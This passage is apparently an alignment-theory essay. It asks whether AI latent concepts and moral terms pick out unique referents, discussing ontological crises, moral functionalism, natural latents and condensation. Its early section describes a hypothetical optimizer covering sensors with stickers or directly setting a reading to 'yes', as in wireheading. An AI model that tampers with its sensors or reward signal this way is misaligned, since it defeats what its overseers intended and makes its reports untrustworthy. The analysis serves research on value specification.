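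This describes the agent's own situation well. The agent is uncertain whether there is a diamond in the box, but not about which variable it cares about. However, that variable has the same correlations with the readings as the wheel does, so only its separate place in the model makes it unique. Its place in the model doesn't help someone who has to find the diamond from its correlations alone.

An agent is in this position when it replaces its model and goes through what de Blanc called an ontological crisis. Suppose the agent with the box changed its model and kept only the diamond's statistical relations to the readings. Two variables in the new model would fit those relations equally well, one for the diamond and one for the wheel, and the agent couldn't use the old probabilities to choose between them.

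The same difficulty arises when one agent has to serve another's values. The helper has its own model, and someone has to tell it which variables in that model the other agent cares about. We could apply Demski's test and ask whether, according to our own model, the helper's estimates track what we care about. Matching our estimates isn't enough, because the helper could do that by fooling us. The wheel does badly on this test, since it tracks the diamond less well than a single sensor does. But we can apply the test only because our own model distinguishes the diamond from the wheel. A helper given only the diamond's role can't apply it for us.

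### What an optimizer does with a cheap realizer

A mistake in 11% of boxes might be tolerable if the helper only made reports, but it is much worse if the helper acts. Suppose the helper has settled on the wheel and wants a "yes". Putting a diamond in the box gives it an 89% chance of a "yes", and covering the sensors gives it 99%, so it covers the sensors. If it can reach the wheel, it can turn the wheel to "yes" directly. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, roughly that a good measure stops being good once someone tries to maximize it. Demski concludes that an approximate version of our values is almost never good enough for an optimizer.

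The wheel no longer plays the diamond's role once the sensors have stickers on them, because the readings are then always positive. But a description that the helper checks only against past data won't stop it from using the stickers. To prevent that, the description would also have to cover what happens when someone tampers with the sensors.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves a similar result for agents that can distort their own reward signal. Everitt and Hutter divide each state of the world into an inner state and a "self-delusion", which determines how the agent distorts the reward it receives. An agent whose utility depends only on the inner state has no incentive to delude itself, but an agent whose utility is the reward signal does best in any state where the delusion fixes the signal at its maximum of 1. They compare the first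 kind of agent with Hibbard's, although Hibbard told them privately that his utility functions were different in spirit.

To build the first kind of agent, a designer has to write a utility function that depends on the inner state and ignores the delusion. Matching the probabilities won't guarantee this, because the wheel has the same joint distribution with the readings as the diamond does, yet where the wheel stops depends on the readings. Anything that distorts the readings therefore also changes the wheel's chance of stopping at "yes".

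## Have theories of moral language met the same problem?

Some philosophers use Lewis's method to explain what words such as "right" and "wrong" mean. Years before Hibbard and de Blanc wrote about agents that replace their models, critics of these philosophers were asking whether moral words have a unique realizer.

The best-known theory of this kind is moral functionalism, which Jackson and Pettit (2023), in *Moral Functionalism*, restate and defend. On their view, "right" names the property that plays the rightness role in folk morality, the opinions that ordinary people share about right and wrong. They divide folk morality into three kinds of clause:

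- Input clauses lead from ordinary descriptions to moral ones. For example, killing is typically wrong.
- Internal role clauses connect moral terms with one another. Many people would accept that the best thing someone can do is always permissible.
- Output clauses lead from moral judgments to behaviour. People who come to believe that they shouldn't eat meat tend to give it up.

Jackson and Pettit's main evidence is the way people argue about moral theories. Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness. Critics object that utilitarianism would sometimes allow us to punish an innocent person, that it obliges us to do what is best however much we must sacrifice, and that nobody could live by it. These objections concern an input clause, an internal clause and an output clause, respectively. Jackson and Pettit think that if utilitarians could answer all such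 objections, there would be nothing left to argue about. Moral functionalism explains why, because utilitarians would have shown that producing the most happiness fills the role of rightness.

Another possible explanation is that the clauses are evidence about rightness and not part of what "right" means. Laskowski and Finlay, in *Conceptual Analysis in Metaethics*, suggest that moral functionalism gets the order backwards. They find it more natural to suppose that we recognize wrongness when we see it, and that this is how we know that hurting someone for fun is wrong.

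People's current moral opinions also conflict, so the definition refers to *mature* folk morality, which is what people would end up accepting once they had thought the conflicts through.

### Turning morality upside down

Consider a tiny moral theory with two internal clauses: every fair act is right, and no act is both right and wrong. All three moral words are theoretical terms, so the Ramsey sentence is

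∃X ∃Y ∃Z ∀a [(Z(a) → X(a)) ∧ ¬(X(a) ∧ Y(a))]

where a ranges over acts and ¬ means "not". X takes the place of "right", Y of "wrong" and Z of "fair".

Rightness, wrongness and fairness realize this theory as X, Y and Z. We can also assign wrongness to X and rightness to Y. No act has both, so that clause still holds. The other clause would require every fair act to be wrong if Z were still fairness, but Z is a variable too, so we can assign unfairness to it. If every unfair act is wrong, the new assignment fits the theory as well as the old one. The Ramsey sentence therefore leaves open whether "right" names rightness or wrongness.

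Philosophers call this the permutation problem, which Laskowski and Finlay credit to Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994). It arises because many moral platitudes relate moral terms to one another. Once we replace all these terms with variables, only the pattern of relations remains, and several assignments of properties to the variables may fit it.

Adding more internal clauses won't help if they have the same symmetry. *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (Smith 2024) defines an act as wrong if there is a decisive moral reason not to do it, permissible if it isn't wrong, and obligatory if there is a decisive moral reason to do it. Suppose we replace every moral term with a variable, including "reason to" and "reason not to". The definitions would still hold if "wrong" named the property of being obligatory, "obligatory" named the property of being wrong, "permissible" named the property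 of not being obligatory, and the two kinds of reason changed places.

Smith's own theory avoids this problem because he explains reasons by what an ideal agent would want, rather than defining them by their relations to other moral terms. He argues that any such agent would want everyone to be helped and would want not to interfere with anyone. As long as "help" and "interfere" keep their ordinary meanings, helping and hindering can't be swapped.

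### Adding ordinary words

Some clauses that contain ordinary words don't prevent the swap either. Nearly everyone accepts that two acts alike in every nonmoral way are also alike morally. This remains true when rightness and wrongness change places, because acts that were morally alike before the swap are still alike after it.

Clauses about motivation seem more useful. People who believe an act is right are usually at least somewhat inclined to do it. If "right" named wrongness, people would usually be inclined to do what they believed was wrong, and they aren't. But Robinson, in *Moral Functionalism, Ethical Quasi-Relativism, and the Canberra Plan*, points out that such clauses are about moral judgments, not moral properties. Similarly, if I judge that a man is dangerous, I will be careful around him whether or not he is.

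Lewis's method also requires that only a theoretical term's reference matter wherever the term occurs. Belief reports don't meet this condition. Suppose that rightness is in fact the property of producing the most happiness. Someone might still believe that an act produces the most happiness without believing that it is right, and feel no inclination to do it. So if a clause links believing that an act is right to being inclined to do it, it is unclear what the clause requires once we replace "right" with a variable.

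Input clauses don't have this difficulty. Suppose we add to the tiny theory that hurting someone for fun is wrong. If "wrong" named rightness, it would be right to hurt people for fun, so the upside-down reading fails. With one more clause, that sharing equally is fair, the Ramsey sentence becomes

∃X ∃Y ∃Z ∀a [(Z(a) → X(a)) ∧ ¬(X(a) ∧ Y(a)) ∧ (Shares(a) → Z(a)) ∧ (Hurts(a) → Y(a))]

where "Shares" and "Hurts" are short for "is an act of equal sharing" and "is an act of hurting someone for fun".

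This is true exactly when no act is of both kinds. An act of both kinds would have to be fair, and therefore right, but it would also have to be wrong. If there is no such act, we can let X and Z both be equal sharing and let Y be hurting someone for fun. The Ramsey sentence therefore makes a claim about the world, much as the copper theory's did. (A bully who shares out kicks equally among three boys might make it false.)

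The role still leaves many possibilities open. If an act is of neither kind, it can be right and fair, right but not fair, wrong, or none of these. We can choose among these four options separately for each such act, so if there are n of them, the role has 4ⁿ realizers, which is more than a million for ten acts.

Further platitudes would reduce this number, but most of the plausible ones have exceptions. Jackson and Pettit's clause is that killing is *typically* wrong. If we moved one forgotten killing from the set of wrong acts to the set of right ones, killing would still be typically wrong. If every set of acts counts as a property, a role made up of such clauses has a huge number of realizers.

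### Too strong or too weak

Williamson raised a general form of this difficulty in *Ethics, supervenience and Ramsey sentences* (2001), a response to Jackson's *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998). Jackson's definitions assume that exactly one sequence of properties satisfies folk morality. Williamson objected that if folk morality is weak enough to guarantee that some sequence satisfies it, it may be weak enough for several sequences to satisfy it.

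For example, suppose folk morality includes the principles that it is always right to save the greater number of lives and always wrong to kill an innocent person. If someone could save five people only by pushing a bystander in front of a runaway trolley, no properties could satisfy both principles and the clause that no act is both right and wrong. "Right" would then name nothing. We can avoid this by changing "always" to "usually" in both principles. But then one realizer makes pushing the bystander right, another makes it wrong, and they fit folk morality equally well.

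Jackson and Pettit's formula gives an odd result in this case. Write T[X, Y, Z] for the condition that folk morality places on the three properties. For our three words, their definition of "right" is

Right(a) ↔ ∃X ∃Y ∃Z (X(a) ∧ T[X, Y, Z])

An act is right, on this definition, if it has a property that fills the first place in some realizer. Unlike Lewis's formula, this doesn't require the realizer to be unique. With a matching definition of "wrong", pushing the bystander is both right and wrong, because one realizer makes it right and another makes it wrong. This happens even though every realizer satisfies the clause that no act is both. If we add Lewis's requirement of uniqueness, "right" again names nothing.

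Several of Jackson and Pettit's replies bear on the dilemma. They think that moral language is too useful for its terms to be empty, so some properties must come close enough to filling the roles. If the roles are too demanding, we can relax them. People once held that atoms couldn't be split, and when physicists split them, people dropped that requirement rather than conclude that atoms didn't exist. Jackson and Pettit find the same attitude in the philosopher J. L. Mackie, who argued in the first part of a 1977 book that nothing fills the moral roles, then discussed ethical questions in the second.

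These are good replies to the worry that nothing fits the role. But a looser role has at least as many realizers as a strict one, so the replies worsen the other half of Williamson's dilemma, the worry that too many things fit. The usefulness of moral language is also no evidence that only one set of properties would make it useful.

Jackson and Pettit hope that critical reflection will lead people to agree on a single mature morality. This would settle which clauses belong to the role, although a theory that everyone accepts can still have several realizers. They also consider that people may end up with several mature moralities, each consistent and similar to the others. Moral words would then differ somewhat in meaning between groups, and some apparent disagreements would be merely verbal. They grant that we may have to accept this, and that there may be "a degree of indeterminacy". This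 seems to be their best answer to multiple realizers, but it gives up the claim that "right" always names one property.

Robinson doubts that a future morality can tell us what people mean now. Suppose there will be several mature moralities, and each living person's moral words already mean what they would mean in one of them. Nobody knows whose words go with which morality, so nobody can tell whether two people arguing about euthanasia really disagree. If instead people's words are not yet tied to any one future morality, those words are probably vague on the questions people argue about most. Robinson adds that people may never agree on what counts as good critical reflection, since that is partly a moral question too.

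### Moral Twin Earth

Even if every moral role had a unique realizer, different communities might have different roles. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons raised this difficulty in the early 1990s with an imaginary planet, Moral Twin Earth, which they adapted from a story by Hilary Putnam. In Putnam's story, a planet has a liquid that looks and behaves like water but isn't H₂O. When the people there say "water", they mean their own liquid, so if they say "water isn't H₂O", they aren't contradicting people on Earth who say that it is.

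*The revenge of Moral Twin Earth* (Stamatiadis-Bréhier, 2023) recounts a thought experiment in which we suppose that people's use of "wrong" depends on an act's consequences on Earth, but on whether the act breaks certain duties on Moral Twin Earth. If the word names whatever property guides its use, it names different properties on the two planets, so their people can't contradict each other with it. Yet if they argued about whether to sacrifice one person to save five, most of us would think they really disagreed.

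Horgan and Timmons first used the story against theories on which causes determine what moral words name, and in 2009 they used it against moral functionalism. Elliott and Isserow reply with an example in *Moral Kombat*. Sonya, from Earth, says that giving to charity is obligatory, and Kano, from the other planet, says that it isn't. Elliott and Isserow grant for the sake of argument that "obligatory" names a different property for each speaker, so both statements are true.

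This looks like a merely verbal dispute. Robinson describes two people who argue about whether football players may pass the ball by punching it. One is thinking of Australian football and the other of soccer, so both are right and there is nothing to settle.

Elliott and Isserow reply that whether two people really disagree depends on what they believe, and that their sentences don't have to contradict each other. Suppose a match will start when it next rains. Kano sees clouds in the east and says the match will begin soon, and Sonya replies that the wind is blowing from the west. Both statements could be true, but Sonya clearly disagrees with him, because she thinks the clouds are moving away.

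The argument about charity works in a similar way. People on both planets believe that obligations give them especially weighty reasons to act that don't depend on self-interest. Sonya therefore believes there are usually such reasons to give to charity, and Kano believes there aren't. They can disagree about this without using any moral words. If the two moralities had less in common, there might be no disagreement to explain. For example, if Kano's people called an act "right" only when it involved vigorous exercise, we would conclude that they were talking about fitness.

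This account of the dispute is convincing as long as "reason" means the same on both planets. Someone might object that "reason" also gets its meaning from its role in a wider theory of what people should do. Elliott and Isserow answer that the two wider theories would still have similar connections to psychology and behaviour, so they would probably conflict there. This answer is less persuasive, because Sonya and Kano could agree about every fact of psychology and behaviour and still seem to disagree about whether to give. Robinson's suggestion fits that case better. He thinks two people who apply "right" to different acts can still have a practical disagreement, because they compete over the same practical consequences, such as what people feel and do once they judge an act to be right.

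Another way to reply to Horgan and Timmons is to find a single role that the properties on both planets fill. Stamatiadis-Bréhier's example is satisfying human needs. A diet of potatoes, corn and game and a diet of rice, fish and greens can both give people the nutrition they need. Similarly, a morality of consequences and a morality of duties might both satisfy important human needs, such as friendship and cooperation. If "right" refers to what satisfies these needs, people on the two planets are talking about the same thing.

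But then both moralities might satisfy these needs perfectly, and the role the two planets share would again have several realizers. The planets would still disagree about particular acts even if they knew all the facts, and the role would not determine which of them was right. Stamatiadis-Bréhier argues that anyone who gives this reply must either accept controversial conclusions about which acts are right or make substantial assumptions about the world to avoid them.

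### How close is this to Newman's objection?

Newman's objection applies in full to the theory with only two internal clauses. Its Ramsey sentence is true of any collection of things, because we can let X, Y and Z all be empty. If we add that some acts are right and others wrong, the collection needs at least two members, but they can be things of any kind.

The upside-down reading is a different kind of failure because it doesn't need an invented relation. It swaps properties that people already talk about (rightness, wrongness and unfairness), which is more like reflecting de Blanc's corridor.

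Real moral platitudes also contain many fixed terms, such as "killing", "sharing" and "suffering". Elliott and Isserow therefore deny that we could make folk morality true just by letting "obligatory" name whatever acts it classes as obligatory. The role of "obligatory" also involves people's motives and behaviour, so the theory might be false. They are right that the theory isn't trivial, but a nontrivial theory can still have many realizers. The clauses about sharing and hurting gave the tiny theory content but still left it with 4ⁿ realizers.

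Jackson and Pettit would probably not accept most of these realizers. They argue that houses differ from other things in more than being called "houses", and they think the same is true of wrong acts. The acts in a set that leaves out one forgotten killing don't seem to differ from other acts in any such way. This defence works only if some sets are better candidates for meaning than others, perhaps because they are more natural in Lewis's sense.

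Moral functionalists have more fixed terms than someone who defines "diamond" by its relations to two sensor readings, because they can assume that everybody already understands "hurting" and "sharing". An agent that builds its model from observations may have to represent hurting and sharing as latent variables too. If we defined those variables only by the four clauses, the upside-down reading would be possible again. "Sharing equally" could name taking everything for oneself, "hurting someone for fun" could name sharing equally, and all four clauses would still be true.

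## Do the most economical latent variables have a unique realizer?

The wheel could differ from the diamond only because the sensor readings left some doubt about what was in the box. Wentworth and David Lorell have developed a theory of latent variables that leave little doubt of this kind. In *Natural Latents* (2025), they ask when two agents who make the same predictions can be sure they can translate each other's concepts. As Quine stressed, models can agree on every prediction and still differ greatly in their internal structure. Yet people do manage to talk to each other, and a small child can learn a new word from a handful of examples, so the child must have narrowed down what the word could mean before hearing it.

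### Mediation and redundancy

Two agents, Alice and Bob, observe the same two things, X₁ and X₂, which might be photographs of a room taken from opposite corners. Alice and Bob give the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂, but each explains the combinations with their own latent variable.

A latent Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂ if they are independent once we know its value:

P(X₁ = x₁ and X₂ = x₂ | Λ = λ) = P(X₁ = x₁ | Λ = λ) × P(X₂ = x₂ | Λ = λ)

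The diamond mediates between its two sensors because their errors are independent. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice's and Bob's latents both mediate, since a latent that didn't would leave some of the connection between the observables unexplained.

A latent is redundant if each observable on its own determines it, so that

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

with probability one, for some functions f₁ and f₂. Wentworth and Lorell's example is the colour of a bicycle, which we can read off any small patch of a picture of it. A natural latent is one that both mediates and is redundant.

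Their main theorem is that a mediator determines every redundant variable. For two observables and latents with separate possible values, the proof is short. Let Λ mediate, and let Λ′ be redundant. Once we know that Λ = λ, the observables are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But both of these equal Λ′. For any value v, therefore,

P(Λ′ = v | λ) = P(f₁(X₁) = v and f₂(X₂) = v | λ) = P(Λ′ = v | λ)²

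Only 0 and 1 equal their own squares, so once we know λ, one value of Λ′ is certain and the others are impossible. Λ′ is therefore a function of Λ.

A natural latent is the most economical mediator, in the sense that we can compute it from any other mediator. It is also the largest redundant variable, because it determines every other redundant variable. If Alice and Bob both have natural latents over the same observables, each can work out the other's.

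### When translation is guaranteed

Suppose Alice wants her latent to be a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent he uses. If hers is natural, the theorem guarantees this. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only a natural latent guarantees it. Bob might use X₁ itself as his latent. X₁ mediates because, once we know it, it has no remaining variation that could correlate with X₂. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁. Bob might instead use X₂, so her latent must also be a function of X₂, which makes it redundant.

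The rival model with an infallible first sensor uses the same latent that Bob chooses. An agent with the original model can't recover its diamond variable from that latent. The diamond variable mediates but isn't redundant, because an estimate of it from a single reading has a 10% chance of being wrong.

The theorem also applies to an agent that replaces its own model. De Blanc's search for a map between two corridors always returned some map, good or bad. If the old latent was natural and the new model explains the same two observables, we know in advance that an exact map from the new latent to the old one exists, though it may be hard to find. For example, if the new latent is the first photograph, mapping it to "there is a diamond" requires recognizing diamonds in photographs.

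### Coins and gases

Observables rarely determine anything exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure how far a latent is from satisfying redundancy and mediation. They measure the redundancy error by the conditional entropy H(Λ | X), the average uncertainty about Λ once we know X. It is zero bits if X determines Λ, and one bit if Λ is still as uncertain as a fair coin toss. They measure the mediation error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which de Blanc also used. With two observables, the uncertainty about a redundant variable given a mediator is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error.

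In their worked example, Carol has a coin and considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and takes the median (in effect, whether heads or tails came up more often). Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The median is nearly redundant, because the second batch usually has the same median as the first. The second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median, almost all of it from coins close to fair. The theorem implies that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits (2 × 0.058) of uncertainty about the median.

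Wentworth and Lorell leave it to the reader to show that 0.058 is enough. If we already know the bias, the second batch tells us nothing more about the first, so

H(median | bias) = H(median | bias, second batch) ≤ H(median | second batch) ≈ 0.058

The actual value is about 0.04 bits. But the median isn't a natural latent, because it doesn't mediate. If 90% of the first batch are heads, we should expect about 90% heads in the second, and we couldn't infer that from the median alone.

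Temperature is a better candidate. In a gas at equilibrium, we can estimate the temperature very precisely from any small chunk that still contains a great many molecules. Two chunks that are far apart have nothing else in common, because collisions soon scramble the details. Temperature is therefore nearly redundant and nearly mediates between the chunks. Wentworth and Lorell offer this as an intuition and don't calculate the errors. We would also have to round the temperature, since no chunk determines every decimal place.

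They advise grouping observables together, because their error bound gets worse as the number of observables grows. A thousand rolls of a biased die work much better as two batches of 500 than as a thousand separate observables. Grouping also helps in the diamond example. One sensor leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about whether there is a diamond. If we replace each sensor with ten, all right 90% of the time and with independent errors, each group of ten leaves only about 0.003 bits.

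### Excluding the wheel

Wentworth and Lorell are concerned with translation between models and don't discuss contrived realizers, but their definition excludes them in two lines. Suppose that in the agent's model Λ = f(O) with probability one, where O stands for the observations. Let Λ\* be anything in the world that has the same joint distribution with the actual observations O\*. Then

P(Λ\* = f(O\*)) = P(Λ = f(O)) = 1

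A second realizer would also equal f(O\*) with probability one, so the two realizers would be equal with probability one. If the sensors never made mistakes, the woman in the next room would have to set her wheel to stop at "yes" after every positive reading and at "no" after every negative one, so it would always stop at the correct answer about the box.

This argument needs only the part of the definition that says all the observations together determine the latent, whether or not each does so separately. We need redundancy and mediation to deal with rival models, where Bob starts with an entirely different latent.

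A role made up of probabilistic relations to the observations has a unique realizer only if the observations determine the latent. If the readings leave some doubt, realizers can differ whenever the world contains some spare randomness, as the example of the separately spun wheels showed. The logician Evert Beth proved a similar result in 1953 for theories in elementary logic. If a theory and the facts stated in its old terms always settle what a new term applies to, the theory implies an explicit definition of the new term in the old ones.

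When the observations nearly determine a yes-or-no latent, its realizers nearly agree. Suppose the readings leave an average of ε bits of uncertainty about the latent. If a reading makes "yes" 1% likely, each realizer is "yes" in 1% of the cases with that reading, so two realizers disagree in at most 2% of them. In general, the limit is twice the probability of the less likely answer, which is never more than the entropy in bits. Averaged over all readings, two realizers therefore disagree in at most a fraction ε of cases. For the original two sensors, ε is 0.26, so the limit is 26%, well above the 11% of boxes in which the wheel and the diamond disagree. With the two groups of ten sensors, any contrived variable that fits the role disagrees with the diamond in fewer than 0.3% of boxes.

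### The latent adds nothing to the observations

A natural latent can be explicitly defined in terms of the observations, as f₁(X₁). In Ketland's framework it would hardly count as theoretical, and an empiricist could accept all of a theory's claims about it. Newman's objection does not apply here because the definition leaves nothing hidden.

This is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to define values. With twenty sensors, "there is a diamond in the box" and "most of the sensors read positive" are almost the same variable, so both realize the role. But if someone covers the sensors with stickers, the two can differ in truth value. The theorem doesn't determine which of them the agent was supposed to care about, because it concerns only the distribution on which Alice and Bob agreed.

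People also care about many things that their observations don't settle, as Hibbard cared about his dogs in the kitchen. In the discussion of *Natural Latents* on the forum LessWrong, a reader suggested that an AI could update on observations a person never makes, and that the person could then recover the latent they care about from the AI's latent. The remaining difficulty, according to the reader, is that typical sensors often don't come close to determining what people care about.

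### Exact natural latents are rare

The two original sensors have no exact natural latent. A redundant variable needs f₁(x₁) = f₂(x₂) for every combination of readings that can occur, and all four can, so f₁ must have the same value for a positive reading as for a negative one. This means only a constant is redundant, and a constant doesn't mediate because the readings are correlated. Wentworth and Lorell point out that, in general, an exact natural latent exists only if the two observables always share some feature and are independent once we know what it is.

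Information theorists met the same difficulty in the 1970s. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) explains two ways they measured what two variables have in common. Péter Gács and János Körner measured the information in the largest redundant variable. Aaron Wyner measured the least information about the observables that a mediator can contain. For the two sensors, the first measure is 0 bits and the second is 0.74 bits. The mutual information, or how much information one reading gives about the other, is 0.32 bits. The three figures differ for most distributions and are equal only if there is an exact natural latent.

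A little noise is enough to separate the smallest mediator from the largest redundant variable. If two sensors always give the same reading, and both readings are equally likely, that reading is a natural latent with one bit of information. If one sensor errs in 1% of cases, the largest redundant variable drops to zero bits. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) therefore calls exact natural latents "measure-zero objects". Nearly all cases need the approximate version of the theory. It works fairly well here, since the accurate sensor's reading satisfies the mediation condition exactly and misses the redundancy condition by only 0.08 bits.

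Even without redundancy, economy can favor one latent over another. By Wyner's figure, the diamond contains 0.74 bits of information about the two original readings, the least that any mediator can contain. The rival latent that copies the first reading contains a full bit. An agent that always preferred the most economical mediator would therefore choose the diamond over the copy, although both models predict the readings equally well. But the wheel also contains 0.74 bits, because it has the same joint distribution with the readings. A preference for economy can therefore help us choose between roles but not between two realizers of the same role.

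### Agents who almost agree

The theorem tolerates small errors in mediation and redundancy, but Alice and Bob must agree exactly on the probabilities of what they observe. In *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell had shown that near agreement isn't always enough.

Their counterexample is a channel that takes in a million random bits and outputs a million bits. Alice is almost sure that the channel works and the output copies the input. Bob is almost sure that it is broken and the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰. Alice's natural latent is the whole message, while Bob's is empty because he thinks the input and output have nothing in common. Both latents are natural to within about a billionth of a bit, but they differ by a million bits of content. The divergence between the two agents' distributions is only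 about 50 bits, roughly the evidence from seeing 50 fair coins in a row land heads.

Wentworth and Lorell found a partial fix. Alice and Bob can each build a latent by resampling, that is, by drawing a new value for each observable from its distribution given the others. Their latents still differ in content, but the agents agree to within about 100 bits on what each value of the latent implies about the channel. In general, though, the bound Wentworth and Lorell proved for this method weakens with each additional observable.

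Some readers replied that the original result is as it should be, because someone who learns that a channel is broken ought to stop treating its output as a message. This seems right, since 50 bits is strong evidence and the two agents disagree about something important. But it means that a person and a machine can't rely on the theorem merely because their predictions have been close so far. A rare case to which they give very different probabilities may be enough to make their concepts differ.

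### Diamonds or scratches

Alice and Bob also have to divide up their observations in the same way. Suppose two cameras, left and right, each photograph the inside of a box on Monday and on Tuesday. Someone tosses a coin each day to decide whether to put a diamond in the box. Each lens has a permanent scratch with probability 1/2. Every photograph clearly shows whether there is a diamond and whether the lens is scratched.

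If X₁ is the left camera's two photographs and X₂ is the right camera's, the natural latent encodes which days had a diamond, because both cameras recorded this and their scratches are independent. Now suppose X₁ is Monday's two photographs and X₂ is Tuesday's. The natural latent then encodes which lenses are scratched, and the diamonds are noise that varies from day to day. The photographs and their probabilities are the same in both cases, but an agent that values the natural latent would care about diamonds under the first division and scratches under the second.

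Wentworth and Lorell state this assumption. They usually picture X₁ and X₂ as separated in space or time, but that doesn't settle whether to divide the data by camera or by day, since the cameras are separated in space and the days in time.

### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) doesn't require us to choose one division into two parts. Demski's *Condensation* (2025) introduces it with the analogy of an information desk. The clerks know nothing themselves and rely on notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A visitor asks one or more questions, and the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The only aim is to minimize the total amount of text the clerk has to fetch.

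Suppose one visitor asks about both the flow of water and the growth of populations. Both answers use differential equations. If each notebook explained them separately, the clerk would fetch the same explanation twice. Putting the explanation in a third notebook with both tags avoids this. But a single notebook containing everything would give a visitor with only one question material they don't need. The most economical arrangement therefore separates the information by subject.

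In the version with probabilities, the questions become given variables Xᵢ and the notebooks become latent variables. Y_J is the latent whose tags are the set J, and the latents with a given tag must together determine the variable it stands for. To answer a question about a set A of given variables, we fetch every latent whose tags overlap A, at a cost of

score(A) = Σ H(Y_J | all Y_K with K ⊋ J), summed over every J that overlaps A

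The condition after the bar means a notebook may rely on others that have all its tags and more, since the clerk fetches those anyway. The score can't be lower than H(X_A), the information in the answer. Eisenstat calls a system of latents a perfect condensation if the score equals H(X_A) for every set A.

The four photographs have a perfect condensation. Put Monday's diamond in a notebook tagged with Monday's two photographs and Tuesday's diamond in one tagged with Tuesday's. Then put the state of each lens in a notebook tagged with that camera's two photographs. In bits, this arrangement compares with two obvious alternatives as follows:

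| Question | Information in the answer | Diamonds and scratches separate | One notebook per photograph | One notebook for everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One photograph | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Both of Monday's | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| All four | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

Condensation therefore finds both the diamonds and the scratches and keeps them separate, whereas natural latents gave us only one or the other, depending on the division.

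### What the objectivity theorem delivers

Eisenstat proved that two good condensations of the same given variables must roughly correspond. The photographs illustrate why this holds in the perfect case. Suppose Bob has another perfect condensation of them. His latents tagged "left, Monday" determine that photograph, and therefore whether there was a diamond on Monday. His latents tagged "right, Monday" also determine whether there was a diamond that day. In a perfect condensation, these two groups are independent once we know the latents that have both tags. By the earlier argument that a mediator determines every redundant variable, Bob's latents with both tags determine Monday's diamond.

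If two condensations are both perfect, then for any set of given variables, the latents in one that have at least those tags jointly determine the corresponding latents in the other, and vice versa. Individual latents need not match, because Bob might copy a widely tagged notebook into a more narrowly tagged one without increasing his score.

The general result, Theorem 6.8 of Eisenstat's paper, covers imperfect condensations. It limits our uncertainty about some of Alice's latents once we know a suitable group of Bob's. One part of the limit is the uncertainty about Alice's latents that remains when we know only certain groups of the given variables. The other part measures how far Bob's latents depart from the independence they would have in a perfect condensation. We may have to include a few more of Bob's latents than in the perfect case, since some of the information may be under neighbouring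 tags.

With only two given variables, a perfect condensation consists of a natural latent tagged with both variables, plus whatever remains of each variable under its own tag. Demski notes that natural latents leave out these remainders. The larger difference is that condensation can describe many overlapping concepts at once, such as diamonds and scratches. Eisenstat also hoped for a less objective theory than Wentworth's, one that explains how agents come to share concepts without implying that there is one correct set. Demski thinks the mathematics doesn't reflect this hope, because under the right conditions it singles out a correct set of latents.

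Perfect condensations don't always exist either. Suppose we toss two fair coins, and the given variables are the first result, the second result and whether they match. Any two of these are independent, so they can't share a notebook without waste. We therefore need three notebooks of one bit each, but the three answers together contain only two bits. Repeated flips of a single coin with an unknown bias don't have a perfect condensation either. The flips share the bias, but one flip gives very little information about it, so a clerk who fetches the bias notebook to answer a question about one flip gets far more than the question requires. Eisenstat has since worked on a weaker condition, under which only sufficiently large groups of given variables have to determine a latent.

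Demski stresses that condensation lets latents contain more than the given variables do, so that new concepts need not be definable in old ones. But in a perfect condensation, the latents contain nothing more. The latents we fetch for A determine X_A, so together they contain H(X_A) bits plus whatever uncertainty about them remains once we know X_A. If the score is exactly H(X_A), no uncertainty remains, and every latent we fetched is a function of X_A. Perfect condensation therefore excludes the wheel for the same reason as natural latents do, and has the same drawback that new concepts must be definable in old ones.

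### What has to be given

Eisenstat avoids calling the given variables observations because, according to Demski, dividing our observations into variables already imposes concepts on them. Demski prefers to think of the given variables as questions we want answered. They can also concern things we already believe in but can't observe directly. By 2026, researchers were describing both theories as starting from agreement on a few variables, such as the readings of scientific instruments, which is supposed to lead to agreement on more abstract concepts.

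The choice of these variables can determine which concepts appear. Suppose we treat the first word of each story in a collection of children's stories as one variable, the second word as another, and so on. Many stories begin "Once upon a time", so the first few variables have a lot in common. If we instead cut passages from random pages, the third word of one passage has no particular connection with the third word of another, and we may find no shared latent even though the language is just as orderly. Clauses might then be better variables than word positions, but choosing them requires already knowing what a clause is.

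The given variables are harder to choose for an agent that is supposed to value diamonds. If they are sensor readings, the agent can identify them without help, but stickers on the sensors can imitate any latent the readings determine. We could instead choose the arrangements of atoms in the left and right halves of the stone. Either half is enough to show that the stone is diamond, so "is diamond" is nearly redundant. A wheel that responds to the sensors doesn't qualify, because its result isn't a function of the atoms in either half, and stickers on the sensors don't change the atoms. But Alice and Bob now have to agree on what counts as an atom and where the stone is before either theorem applies. Yudkowsky's agent lost track of diamonds because its new model had changed what it took atoms to be.

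## Can varied data or experiments settle which internal variable is meant?

Natural latents and condensation are attempts to describe variables that any good model would contain. Statisticians usually assume instead that the data come from a certain kind of model, then ask how much of that model the data determine. A latent is identifiable up to a given kind of relabeling if any two models that meet the assumptions and assign the same probabilities to the observations differ only by that kind of relabeling.

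### Two heaters, or a boiler and a draught

Suppose two neighbouring rooms each have a heater, and some warmth leaks between them. Let z₁ and z₂ be the outputs of the left and right heaters, measured from their averages. They are independent standard Gaussians, so each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The thermometers in the two rooms, also measured from their averages, read

x₁ = 3z₁ + z₂

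x₂ = z₁ + 3z₂

Now rotate the latents by 45 degrees:

w₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

w₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

If we adjust the map to match, the readings are exactly what they were:

x₁ = 2√2 w₁ − √2 w₂

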